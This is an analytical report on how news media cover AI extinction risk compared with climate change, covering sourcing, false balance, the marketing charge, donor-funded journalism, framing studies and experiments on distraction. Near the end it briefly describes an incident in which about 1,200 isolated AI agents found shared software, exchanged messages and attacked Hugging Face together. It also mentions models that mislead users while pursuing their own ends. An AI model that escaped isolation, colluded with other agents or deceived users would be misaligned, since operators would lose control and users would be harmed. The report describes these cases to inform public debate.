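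Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, is more critical of journalists than Vicsek and colleagues are. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he concludes that AI coverage tends to be led by industry and often takes industry's claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic focus, and Canadian research that found very few critical voices in the established media. The three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues chose have more specialist reporters than most outlets, which may explain the difference.

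All these figures describe AI news in general, and an article about a new Microsoft product will naturally quote Microsoft. Coverage of extinction risk could have quite different sources. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) asks who promotes the idea of AI as an existential risk in the British news and whose views are missing. But her close reading of selected articles can't show how often each kind of source appears. Nobody seems to have done that count for the September 2026 coverage.

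### When balance misleads

When sources disagree, news organisations traditionally quote both sides and let the audience decide. Climate researchers showed that this can badly distort coverage. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Max Boykoff, who now directs MeCCO, and Jules Boykoff examined a random sample of 636 news articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35 percent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution. The remaining 12 percent split almost evenly between articles that mainly doubted the human contribution and articles that presented only the human contribution.

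Climate scientists were far less evenly divided than those proportions suggested. Each article might have looked fair on its own, but together they gave readers the impression that the scientific question was still open. The practice also helped the companies and think tanks that supplied the doubters, because editors who wanted two sides needed someone to represent the second.

It has since become much rarer in newspapers. For a 2021 update of the study, Lucy McAllister and her colleagues examined 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in five countries. They judged that about 90 percent represented the human role in climate change accurately, though some conservative papers did markedly worse. But a 2019 study by Alexander Petersen and colleagues found that 386 prominent contrarians appeared in 49 percent more media articles than 386 leading climate scientists, although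 the two groups were about level in a selection of mainstream outlets. Some of those articles must have quoted the contrarians in order to criticise them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who calls the fear of extinction a panic, thinks the media are now making the same mistake about AI. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she criticises a cinema documentary for putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky as though their views deserved equal weight. She defines false balance as treating two views as equally valid when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one of them.

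Experts are more divided over AI extinction risk than over climate change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, in which 2,778 people who had presented work at leading conferences estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more. These numbers are weak evidence about the actual risk, because most of the researchers who received the survey didn't answer it and skill at building AI doesn't make anyone good at predicting its effects. They do show that the field is divided, so a reporter who quoted only one side would misrepresent it.

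Equal time can still mislead because it sorts a wide range of opinion into two camps. A researcher who thinks the risk is 3 percent and wants more safety testing fits neither "we are all going to die" nor "this is nonsense", and would probably make duller television than someone who holds either view. Sometimes both camps come from the industry. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, sets Hinton's warnings beside the prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. A programme that invited both men would appear balanced, but both would tell viewers that AI is about to become enormously powerful, and nobody would present the view that it might just be a useful tool.

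Weiss-Blatt makes a stronger case when she asks journalists to tell the audience what their guests have argued elsewhere. For example, the documentary introduces Connor Leahy as another pessimistic expert without mentioning that he has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. The same rule would require an optimist to disclose shares in an AI company.

Better questions from interviewers would also help. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more. Ball also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Evan Hubinger, Coxon's former colleague, had arrived at a risk of more than 10 percent. Such an estimate may rest on a long chain of reasoning or on a feeling, and the audience can't tell which unless somebody asks.

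### Whether the warnings sell AI

Weiss-Blatt (2023) was already writing about "AI Panic Marketing" in April 2023, and the accusation became prominent again after Coxon's resignation. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, says the technology industry persuaded the press to repeat "doomsday gibberish". He exaggerates a little when he says reporters told the public that software had reached human-level awareness, which Coxon did not claim. Other critics argue more carefully, and they don't all accuse the industry of the same thing.

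Michael Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising to investors. He doesn't claim that the danger is fake. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A technology that could end civilisation sounds worth the money and easily capable of routine office work. Horváthová cites research from the turn of the century which found investors willing to fund practically anything that claimed a link to the internet.

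Some evidence points against the view that the warnings are a sales campaign. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowerment. Companies evidently don't choose extinction as their message when they pay for advertising, at least to consumers. AI shares also fell during the September warnings, and Sam Altman put off OpenAI's share sale, citing safety. Share prices fall for many reasons, and the sale may still go ahead, but one wouldn't expect either event from a successful sales campaign.

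Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, argues that companies use apocalyptic claims to influence regulation. The usual argument is that large companies can afford strict rules and their smaller rivals can't. Altman did ask Congress for regulation in 2023. But OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 a year later, and in 2025 NBC News reported that the company had made legal threats against non-profit groups that criticised it. The groups in the story included the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause. OpenAI's treatment of the institute is hard to explain if the institute's warnings helped its business.

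Perhaps the company welcomes warnings that make its product sound powerful without requiring anything of the company, like the one-sentence statement of 2023, but fights those that would cost it money.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) considers it a waste of time to guess what executives believe. She argues that talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid scrutiny of the harms AI already does, whatever their motives. She finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But they also spoke up within days of Coxon's resignation, which explains the timing at least as well. Researchers have separately tested in experiments whether the warnings distract the public.

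Ball makes the argument that depends least on anyone being dishonest. He believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has taught everyone to see AI as the creation of geniuses whom outsiders can't question. As a result, he says, journalists assume that the people who make the technology must know best where it is going. The studies of quoted sources offer some support for this, especially their finding that the *Times* tends to call insiders "experts" and everyone else "outside experts". An engineer does know things about current systems that a philosopher or a historian doesn't, but it is a mistake to assume that this knowledge extends to the next ten years of human history.

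### What the accused reply

The warnings are older than the AI companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would probably take control eventually, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings to show that Coxon had said nothing new, but they also count against the idea that the industry invented the story. OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015, and earlier that year Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The fear seems to have helped create some of the companies, rather than the other way round, though they can still use it now.

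People who warn after giving up money are also hard to describe as salesmen. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI later dropped the condition. A sacrifice of this size is good evidence that a person is sincere but no evidence that he is right, since people have given up much more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

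Some warnings come from academics who have no AI product to sell, such as Bengio and Stuart Russell. They can still have a stake. Bengio, for example, runs a non-profit laboratory that depends on donations, and some of its backers also fund campaigns about extinction risk. But donors who fund safety research don't gain when more people buy chatbots, so any bias this funding creates is different from the one Serazio describes.

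Finally, some writers both distrust the companies and fear their product. If the warnings were meant as advertising, they failed with these writers. On the day Lennard's column appeared, *The Nation*, another left-wing American magazine, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in *Current Affairs*, leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why private companies should have the power to take such risks.

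The marketing charge therefore explains some of what executives say, particularly when they describe a terrible danger and then say their own company should keep building the technology, but it explains very little of the warnings from Turing, Bengio or Kokotajlo. To tell these cases apart, a reporter can ask what each source stands to gain if the audience believes the warning and acts on it.

### Who pays for the reporting

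As news organisations have become poorer, foundations have paid for a growing amount of reporting on both climate catastrophe and AI extinction risk. Critics make much the same objections to this funding for each topic.

The best-known example of donor-funded climate coverage is the Associated Press, whose 2022 expansion relied on more than $8 million over three years from five philanthropies, including the Rockefeller and Hewlett foundations. The money was to pay for about 20 new climate journalists, and the AP kept full control of what they wrote. Covering Climate Now also depends on donations. It started with $1 million from the Schumann Media Center, a foundation run by the television journalist Bill Moyers.

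Editorial control protects individual stories, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that donors influence which subjects get covered. A foundation that pays for climate reporters instead of crime reporters changes what the AP covers, even if it never edits a story. Defenders can reply that advertisers have always had a similar influence, for example by keeping sports sections well funded. Grant funding is also fragile, since a newsroom that hires people on a three-year grant has to find another source for their salaries when it ends.

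In AI, most of the argument is about the Tarbell Center, which started in 2022 and pays journalists to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Fellows take a ten-week course on AI and journalism and spend nine months at an outlet such as Bloomberg, the *Guardian* or *Time*. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists stipends of $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and up to $110,000 for experienced ones. The programme grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

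The Tarbell Center's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million. All three donors take extinction risk seriously. The center has also been open about its interest in the subject. *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* offered fellows the chance to cover topics "such as global poverty and existential risks", and *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* says journalists can drive engagement with specific policy proposals.

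The dispute became public because of an NBC story about OpenAI's legal threats. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in it, was a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure without announcing it. OpenAI apparently didn't dispute the reporting, but readers should have known about the connection from the start, and they learned of it only because OpenAI complained.

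Tarbell's main safeguard is what its director, Cillian Crosson, calls a strict firewall. The host newsroom assigns and edits the stories, and neither Tarbell nor its donors have a say in them. People at several of the newsrooms confirmed this to Tani, though not on the record. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, has a similar policy. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder and says that funders have no editorial involvement. Tani accepts that the fellows have produced newsworthy scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thinks editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. A leading expert on the ethics of non-profit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

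The most detailed attack on the programme, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, reviews the 2025 fellows' articles and finds that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples partly undermine its case, because only one, about models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, has much to do with extinction. The others, which include chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, data security, cheating, bigotry and data centres' energy use, are close to the present-day harms that Lennard and Ball say the extinction debate hides. The article also doesn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who may well write about the same things.

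Some groups try to influence coverage more directly. The Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk, according to Weiss-Blatt. The center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, appears in the documentary as a moderate between two extremes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, writes opinion articles for newspapers. *AI X-risk in the News* reports its tests of how well news items raise awareness of the danger. Environmental groups have likewise pitched stories and placed opinion pieces for decades. Accurate labels protect readers by showing who wrote a piece and who paid for it.

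AI companies also spend money on the media, and they spend more. By January 2025, OpenAI had agreements with 19 publishers and news organisations, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). The four newsrooms, in cities including Pittsburgh and Kansas City, were the first it funded directly. The year before, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had complained about the "welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money". In 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show with about 70,000 viewers per episode, for a couple of hundred million dollars. OpenAI promised to respect the show's editorial independence, but The Nation (2026) suspects that it bought the show because it was unhappy with how other outlets covered the company.

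In *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), Axios discloses its agreement with OpenAI and says it has editorial independence. Its headlines don't suggest an obvious effect on its coverage. In May 2024, before the deal, it declared that the "doomers" had lost, and in September 2026, while OpenAI was one of its funders, it reported prominently on the extinction debate. The *New York Times* has the opposite conflict of interest, because it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and so has a financial reason to think badly of the company. Yet in early 2024, after the lawsuit began, two thirds of the people quoted in Barakat's sample of its AI coverage worked for technology companies.

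## How the two dangers are described

News articles about the harms of AI mostly cover jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination. Between 2022 and late 2024, about one in 14 of them raised the possibility of AI ending humanity or bringing down civilisation. News sites began using warning language about AI much more often around 2023, while American sites have largely stopped using "climate crisis". Some commentators rank one danger above the other, and others dismiss both as the same old fear.

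### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

The most detailed figures come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a world news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms, and kept those from national news outlets. After excluding articles they couldn't access because of paywalls or dead links, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise each harm in a sentence. GPT-4o found harms in 16,312 articles.

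Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand. They started from a list of AI risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies, and added categories when a harm didn't fit. One category they added was existential risk, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. GPT-4o then sorted the remaining summaries.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles that report harms |
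|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, political manipulation) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse, hate speech, violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

One article can count in several rows. The table also omits six categories of harm that GPT-4o classified too inaccurately to include, so existential risk ranks fifth only among the remaining six.

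The 7.2 percent of articles about harm equals about 2.8 percent of all the AI articles in the sample. If the same proportion held in Simon's later data, where AI appeared in a tenth of all stories, existential risk would have taken up about 0.3 percent of the news, roughly a seventh of climate change's share. This estimate is rough because the two samples cover different outlets and mostly different years.

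The true figure may be lower than 7.2 percent. In the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o found 95 percent of the existential harms, but a quarter of the harms it labeled existential were something else, so it counted about 48 where the researchers had counted 38. If it overcounted to the same degree elsewhere, the true figure should be closer to 6 percent. The instructions printed in the paper also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying mistake. If GPT-4o did receive that definition, it must have sorted the harms by the category's name instead.

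Among articles about harm, existential risk appeared in 9 percent of those from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent of those from North America, and least often in those from Africa. It appeared in 9.1 percent of such articles at outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-leaning, and 6.8 percent at those it rates as left-leaning. Environmental harm was more common at left-leaning outlets, appearing in 2.4 percent of these articles compared with 0.7 percent at right-leaning ones.

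The same researchers compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). This time they used GPT-4o to sort the harms from 12,385 articles into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Extinction is not one of the seven categories. The closest, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes machines that pursue their own goals against human wishes, but also ordinary unreliability and decisions that nobody can explain.

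| Country | Most covered risk | Second | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Socioeconomic and environmental harm (37%) | Malicious use (31%) | 20% |
| United Kingdom | Malicious use (38%) | Socioeconomic and environmental harm (37%) | 19% |
| India | Malicious use (35%) | Socioeconomic and environmental harm (29%) | 15% |
| Australia | Malicious use (39%) | Socioeconomic and environmental harm (35%) | 14% |
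| Israel | Malicious use (35%) | Discrimination and toxicity (26%) | 21% |
| South Africa | Socioeconomic and environmental harm (45%) | Malicious use (33%) | 18% |

The South African figures are based on only 206 articles and the Israeli figures on 266, compared with almost 8,000 from the United States. The two studies also use the same news database and method and cover the same period, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

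Left- and right-leaning American outlets often named the same category of AI risk but meant different things by it. Right-leaning outlets gave malicious use the most attention, often meaning the use of AI to push left-wing views, while left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Under AI system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, and right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but no counts.

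A right-leaning outlet that mentions extinction more often does not necessarily take it more seriously. Hot Air supplied more articles than any other right-leaning American outlet in the six-country sample. In September 2026 it published *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026). Strom opens by suggesting that someone planned the "AI panic", but concedes that there is no direct proof. GPT-4o recorded the harms that an article described, so it may well have counted articles that mocked the fear of extinction along with those that expressed it.

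### The language of warning after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied how journalists word sentences about AI. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. These articles contained 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

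The researchers used frame semantics, a theory of meaning in which a word calls to mind a whole situation with standard roles. This is different from framing in Entman's sense, which is the slant of a story. One of their examples is "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" evokes a frame called Warning, in which "artists" fills the role of Speaker and "against using AI-generated images" fills the role of Topic. A keyword search would find this sentence too, but it couldn't distinguish people who warn about AI from an AI system that warns a driver about ice. Software labelled the frames in every sentence, about 420,000 in all.

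| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

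(The last two rows come from 400 sentences that two people coded by hand, and the ranges show their separate results.)

According to the paper's summary, media attention rose tenfold, but the number of articles rose only a little over sixfold. Each article also mentioned AI about a third more often, so total mentions rose between eightfold and ninefold. Even that may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before the launch.

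The change in tone is clearer. The Warning frame became three times as common relative to other frames. The rise in articles with a danger-related frame is weaker evidence, because an article that mentions AI more often has more chances to contain one. The share of all frames that were danger-related avoids this problem, and it rose by about a quarter.

Much of the increase concerned particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But sentences about a broad or unspecified threat roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences. The study doesn't count extinction separately, so its figures don't show how many of these sentences were about the end of humanity.

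ChatGPT probably wasn't the only cause. The second period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included the letter calling for a pause, Hinton's resignation and the first two days of the extinction statement. Comparing two six-month periods can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of warnings by famous people, and Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim it can.

The share of sentences that described AI as thinking, learning or speaking fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent, although their number grew. Any rise in alarm therefore did not come from journalists describing AI as more human.

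### The rise and fall of "climate crisis"

The language of climate coverage has moved in the opposite direction since 2021. In 2019, Greta Thunberg asked people to replace "climate change" with terms such as "climate breakdown", "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". The same year, the *Guardian* told its journalists to use "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" for the broader effects of warming, because it thought the older term no longer conveyed how serious the situation was.

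Other outlets followed only briefly. In FAIR figures published by Truthdig, "climate crisis" peaked at 0.7 percent of stories on American national news sites in November 2021, the month of the Glasgow summit. Its use has since declined faster than that of the neutral term, "climate change". In 2021, about six stories used "climate change" for every one that used "climate crisis". In early 2026, the ratio was about eleven to one, though this is imprecise because FAIR's figures are rounded.

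"Climate emergency" has always been rarer, and nobody seems to have published a comparable series for it. Climate Matters, from a Hamburg group, found that the American and German press did not use such terms widely. In the Spanish newspapers that MeCCO follows, three extra search terms together added 11.9 percent, so "climate emergency" can account for no more than that.

The Hamburg researchers use their figures to answer critics who call climate coverage alarmist. The word "crisis" was becoming more common, but they argue that journalists who use it are acknowledging real damage. Their post is undated, but the increase they describe probably came before the American decline.

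Word counts are only indirect evidence of alarmism. A calm *Guardian* guide to choosing a heat pump can use "climate crisis" because of the style guide, while an article in another paper predicting the collapse of civilisation can use "climate change". A proper test would compare the claims in articles with the scientific evidence. Some stories do exaggerate. In July 2017, for example, the libertarian magazine *Reason* reported that climate scientists had denounced a "scaremongering" article in *New York* magazine. But the best-documented error in climate coverage was the false balance of the 1990s, which made the problem look more doubtful than it was.

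The language became milder even though the climate had not improved. The years from 2015 to 2025 were the 11 warmest on record, and the planet is now absorbing more energy than it releases by the widest margin ever measured.

### Ranking one danger against the other

The best-known comparison came from Geoffrey Hinton, who told Reuters in May 2023 that AI might be a "more urgent" threat than climate change. Straight Arrow News, which tracks which outlets cover a story, lists versions of this one in Hong Kong, Japan, Canada, India, Israel and Romania. It calls the story a "Media Miss by the left" because none of the 11 outlets it found leans left, but that is a small sample, and most of them ran the Reuters text.

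"More urgent" is also a narrower claim than "worse". A burst pipe is more urgent than a leaking roof, even if the roof will cost more to repair. Hinton told Reuters that climate change was a huge risk too and that he didn't want to devalue it, but the headline left this out.

The extinction statement published later that month compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't mention climate change. It used the words "such as" to introduce those two risks as examples, so it didn't rule out climate change. They are also closer parallels for a danger that might kill a great many people quickly. Still, a reader who saw only the statement could conclude that climate change was no longer among the world's gravest problems.

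The environmental writer Bill McKibben treats climate change as a precedent for AI. A hostile Dossier article, *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, quotes him as saying that after "our failure to heed the early warnings about climate change" it would be smart to think AI through. Dossier accuses him of adding to his "catalog of apocalypses". But the early climate warnings, on which his argument depends, were broadly right.

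The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) appeared on 4 September, four days before Jacob Coxon's resignation. It accepts that climate change is real and will cost trillions, but complains that newspapers publish endless articles about heatwaves and hosepipe bans and very few about AI that might kill everyone. Its main argument compares the World Health Organization's forecast that climate change will cause an extra quarter of a million deaths a year with a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of catastrophe at one in 20.

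The conclusion follows from those figures, since one-twentieth of eight billion people is 400 million, and climate change would take 1,600 years to kill that many at the WHO's rate. But the two figures are different kinds of estimate. The WHO added up expected deaths from a few specific causes, such as heat and malaria, so its total is incomplete but can be checked. The one in 20 is the median answer in an opinion survey, and it also covers outcomes that people might survive.

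The column also overstates the odds. It describes the survey's answer as a chance of losing everyone "very soon", but one version of the question gave a century and another set no time limit. It calls one in 20 roughly the kindest figure AI experts will offer, but that was the median, so half the respondents gave that figure or a lower one. It contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with climatologists, none of whom gives a one in four chance that everyone will be dead by 2040. But Amodei's 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction.

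The complaint that coverage is disproportionate is stronger, because AI extinction risk seems to have received only a fraction of the coverage that climate did before September 2026. Whether that was too little depends on how likely extinction is, which is the point in dispute.

The magazine had published nearly the opposite view in May. The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) reviewed a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive whom it called "the Al Gore of AI", and its author didn't believe the warnings. Both articles present climate concern as overdone, but the May author thinks fear of AI is overdone too, while the September author thinks it isn't.

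### The argument from past false alarms

After Coxon's resignation, several commentators argued that people have always predicted the end of the world and that AI is only the latest example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) goes back to the 1920s and 1930s, when prominent people said that another war would wipe out European civilisation. He quotes the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller's list continues with alarms about the rise of Japan, then China, then terrorism, but it doesn't include climate change.

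Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) groups Coxon with Thunberg and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would soon starve. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also cites failed predictions of famine and overpopulation. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls the end of the world one of humanity's oldest catch cries.

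Ehrlich extended a trend and underestimated how much more food farmers could grow. A forecast that AI will keep improving until it kills everyone could go wrong in a similar way. Forecasts with specific dates have an especially bad record, which is a reason to doubt "by the end of the decade". Ball points out that AI experts have also misjudged their own field. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but five years later hospitals still needed them.

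But critics usually choose their examples because the predictions failed, and even then some of the examples are poor. CSIS mocks a pundit who warned in 2019 that tens of millions would die quickly in the next pandemic, and answers that COVID-19 killed 7 million, which is the count of confirmed deaths. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years. The pundit's number was too high, but the warning came a year before a deadly pandemic began, so it shouldn't be counted as a false alarm.

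Issues & Insights is careless with its quotations. It opens by quoting Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", but a few lines later it gives his actual words, that the people building AI believe it "could". The Thunberg line comes from a 2018 post sharing an article about a scientist's warning. The five years it mentions were the time left to stop using fossil fuels, not the time left to live. The editorial also answers Jimmy Carter's worry about the world's oil reserves with a figure for American reserves alone.

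People sometimes prevent a disaster by acting on a warning. Strom's title includes Y2K, the fear that computers would crash when the year 2000 began. Programmers spent years fixing the fault, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that it was harmless. Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial that says society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If so, warnings may help society decide, and the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the people who feared one were foolish.

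A record of survival is also poor evidence against a forecast expressed as a probability. Suppose a reader considers two views equally likely: that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, or that the chance is 0.1 percent. Ten years pass and everyone is alive. The first view gave that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99.9 percent, so the reader's confidence in the first should now be:

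0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47

It has fallen only from 50 to 47 percent. Mueller sees the same problem and jokes that the alarmists will be free to say they were "90 percent right". Morgenthau's prediction was much easier to refute because he treated the war as certain. So was the prediction by Guy McPherson, an ecologist, that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. The writer Andrew Doyle mentions McPherson as the sort of climate alarmist who makes it tempting to dismiss the warnings about AI.

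A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, argues that forecasts should start from how often something has happened before, which for human extinction is never. But nobody could observe any other number, because no one would be left to record an extinction. The post concedes that the past is only a mild comfort. A fairer record would include warnings of disasters that people can survive, such as wars, famines and pandemics, and some of those warnings came true.

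Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern in how predictions of technological doom spread, and says that this pattern is separate from how plausible any one prediction is. The pattern may help explain why people were ready to listen to Coxon, but only evidence about AI can show whether he is right.

### How far the evidence differs

That evidence is much weaker than the evidence for dangerous warming, a more modest claim than extinction. Since the 1970s, climate models have mostly predicted later warming fairly well. McPherson's prediction was never the mainstream view, so its failure doesn't count against mainstream climate science, and it has no bearing on AI.

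AI extinction has no comparable record. People who fear it rely on arguments about what very capable systems would do, on expert opinion, and increasingly on incidents. The most striking so far is the Hugging Face break-in. The Spectator Australia, drawing on reports by OpenAI and two independent investigators, says that about 1,200 AI agents meant to stay isolated found shared software, used it to exchange 70,000 messages, and attacked the site together. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, considers this more than halfway to a full takeover.

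The incident gives the fear some basis in fact, because AI systems coordinated against the wishes of the people running them, as early warnings had said they might. It doesn't show that such systems could defeat every human attempt to stop them, or that they would kill everyone if they could, and those claims still rest on argument.

Journalists could help test these arguments by asking both sides for short-term predictions and checking them. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent within a decade should have some idea of what AI systems will do in the next year or two if that estimate is right, and a sceptic should be able to say what would change their mind.

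## What coverage does to public concern, and what concern does to coverage

Headlines about extinction make people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it. Experiments have found no consistent sign that such headlines also make people care less about the harms AI does now, which many critics had feared. Coverage seems to have little influence on how much people worry about the climate. British concern stayed level through the surge of news around the Glasgow summit in 2021, and about as many Americans worry now as before coverage shrank.

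### Testing the distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI extinction reduces concern about AI's present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

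Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, another's described its present harms, and the third's described its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

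Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
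| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one did, and it rose slightly in the larger third experiment. But that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect among the Britons who made up half of the second experiment's sample.

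The impact rating is also questionable. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of present harms, existential harms and AI's benefits about the same. If they had been thinking of human extinction, they would probably have rated its impact higher. Some may have given high ratings to anything that sounded important.

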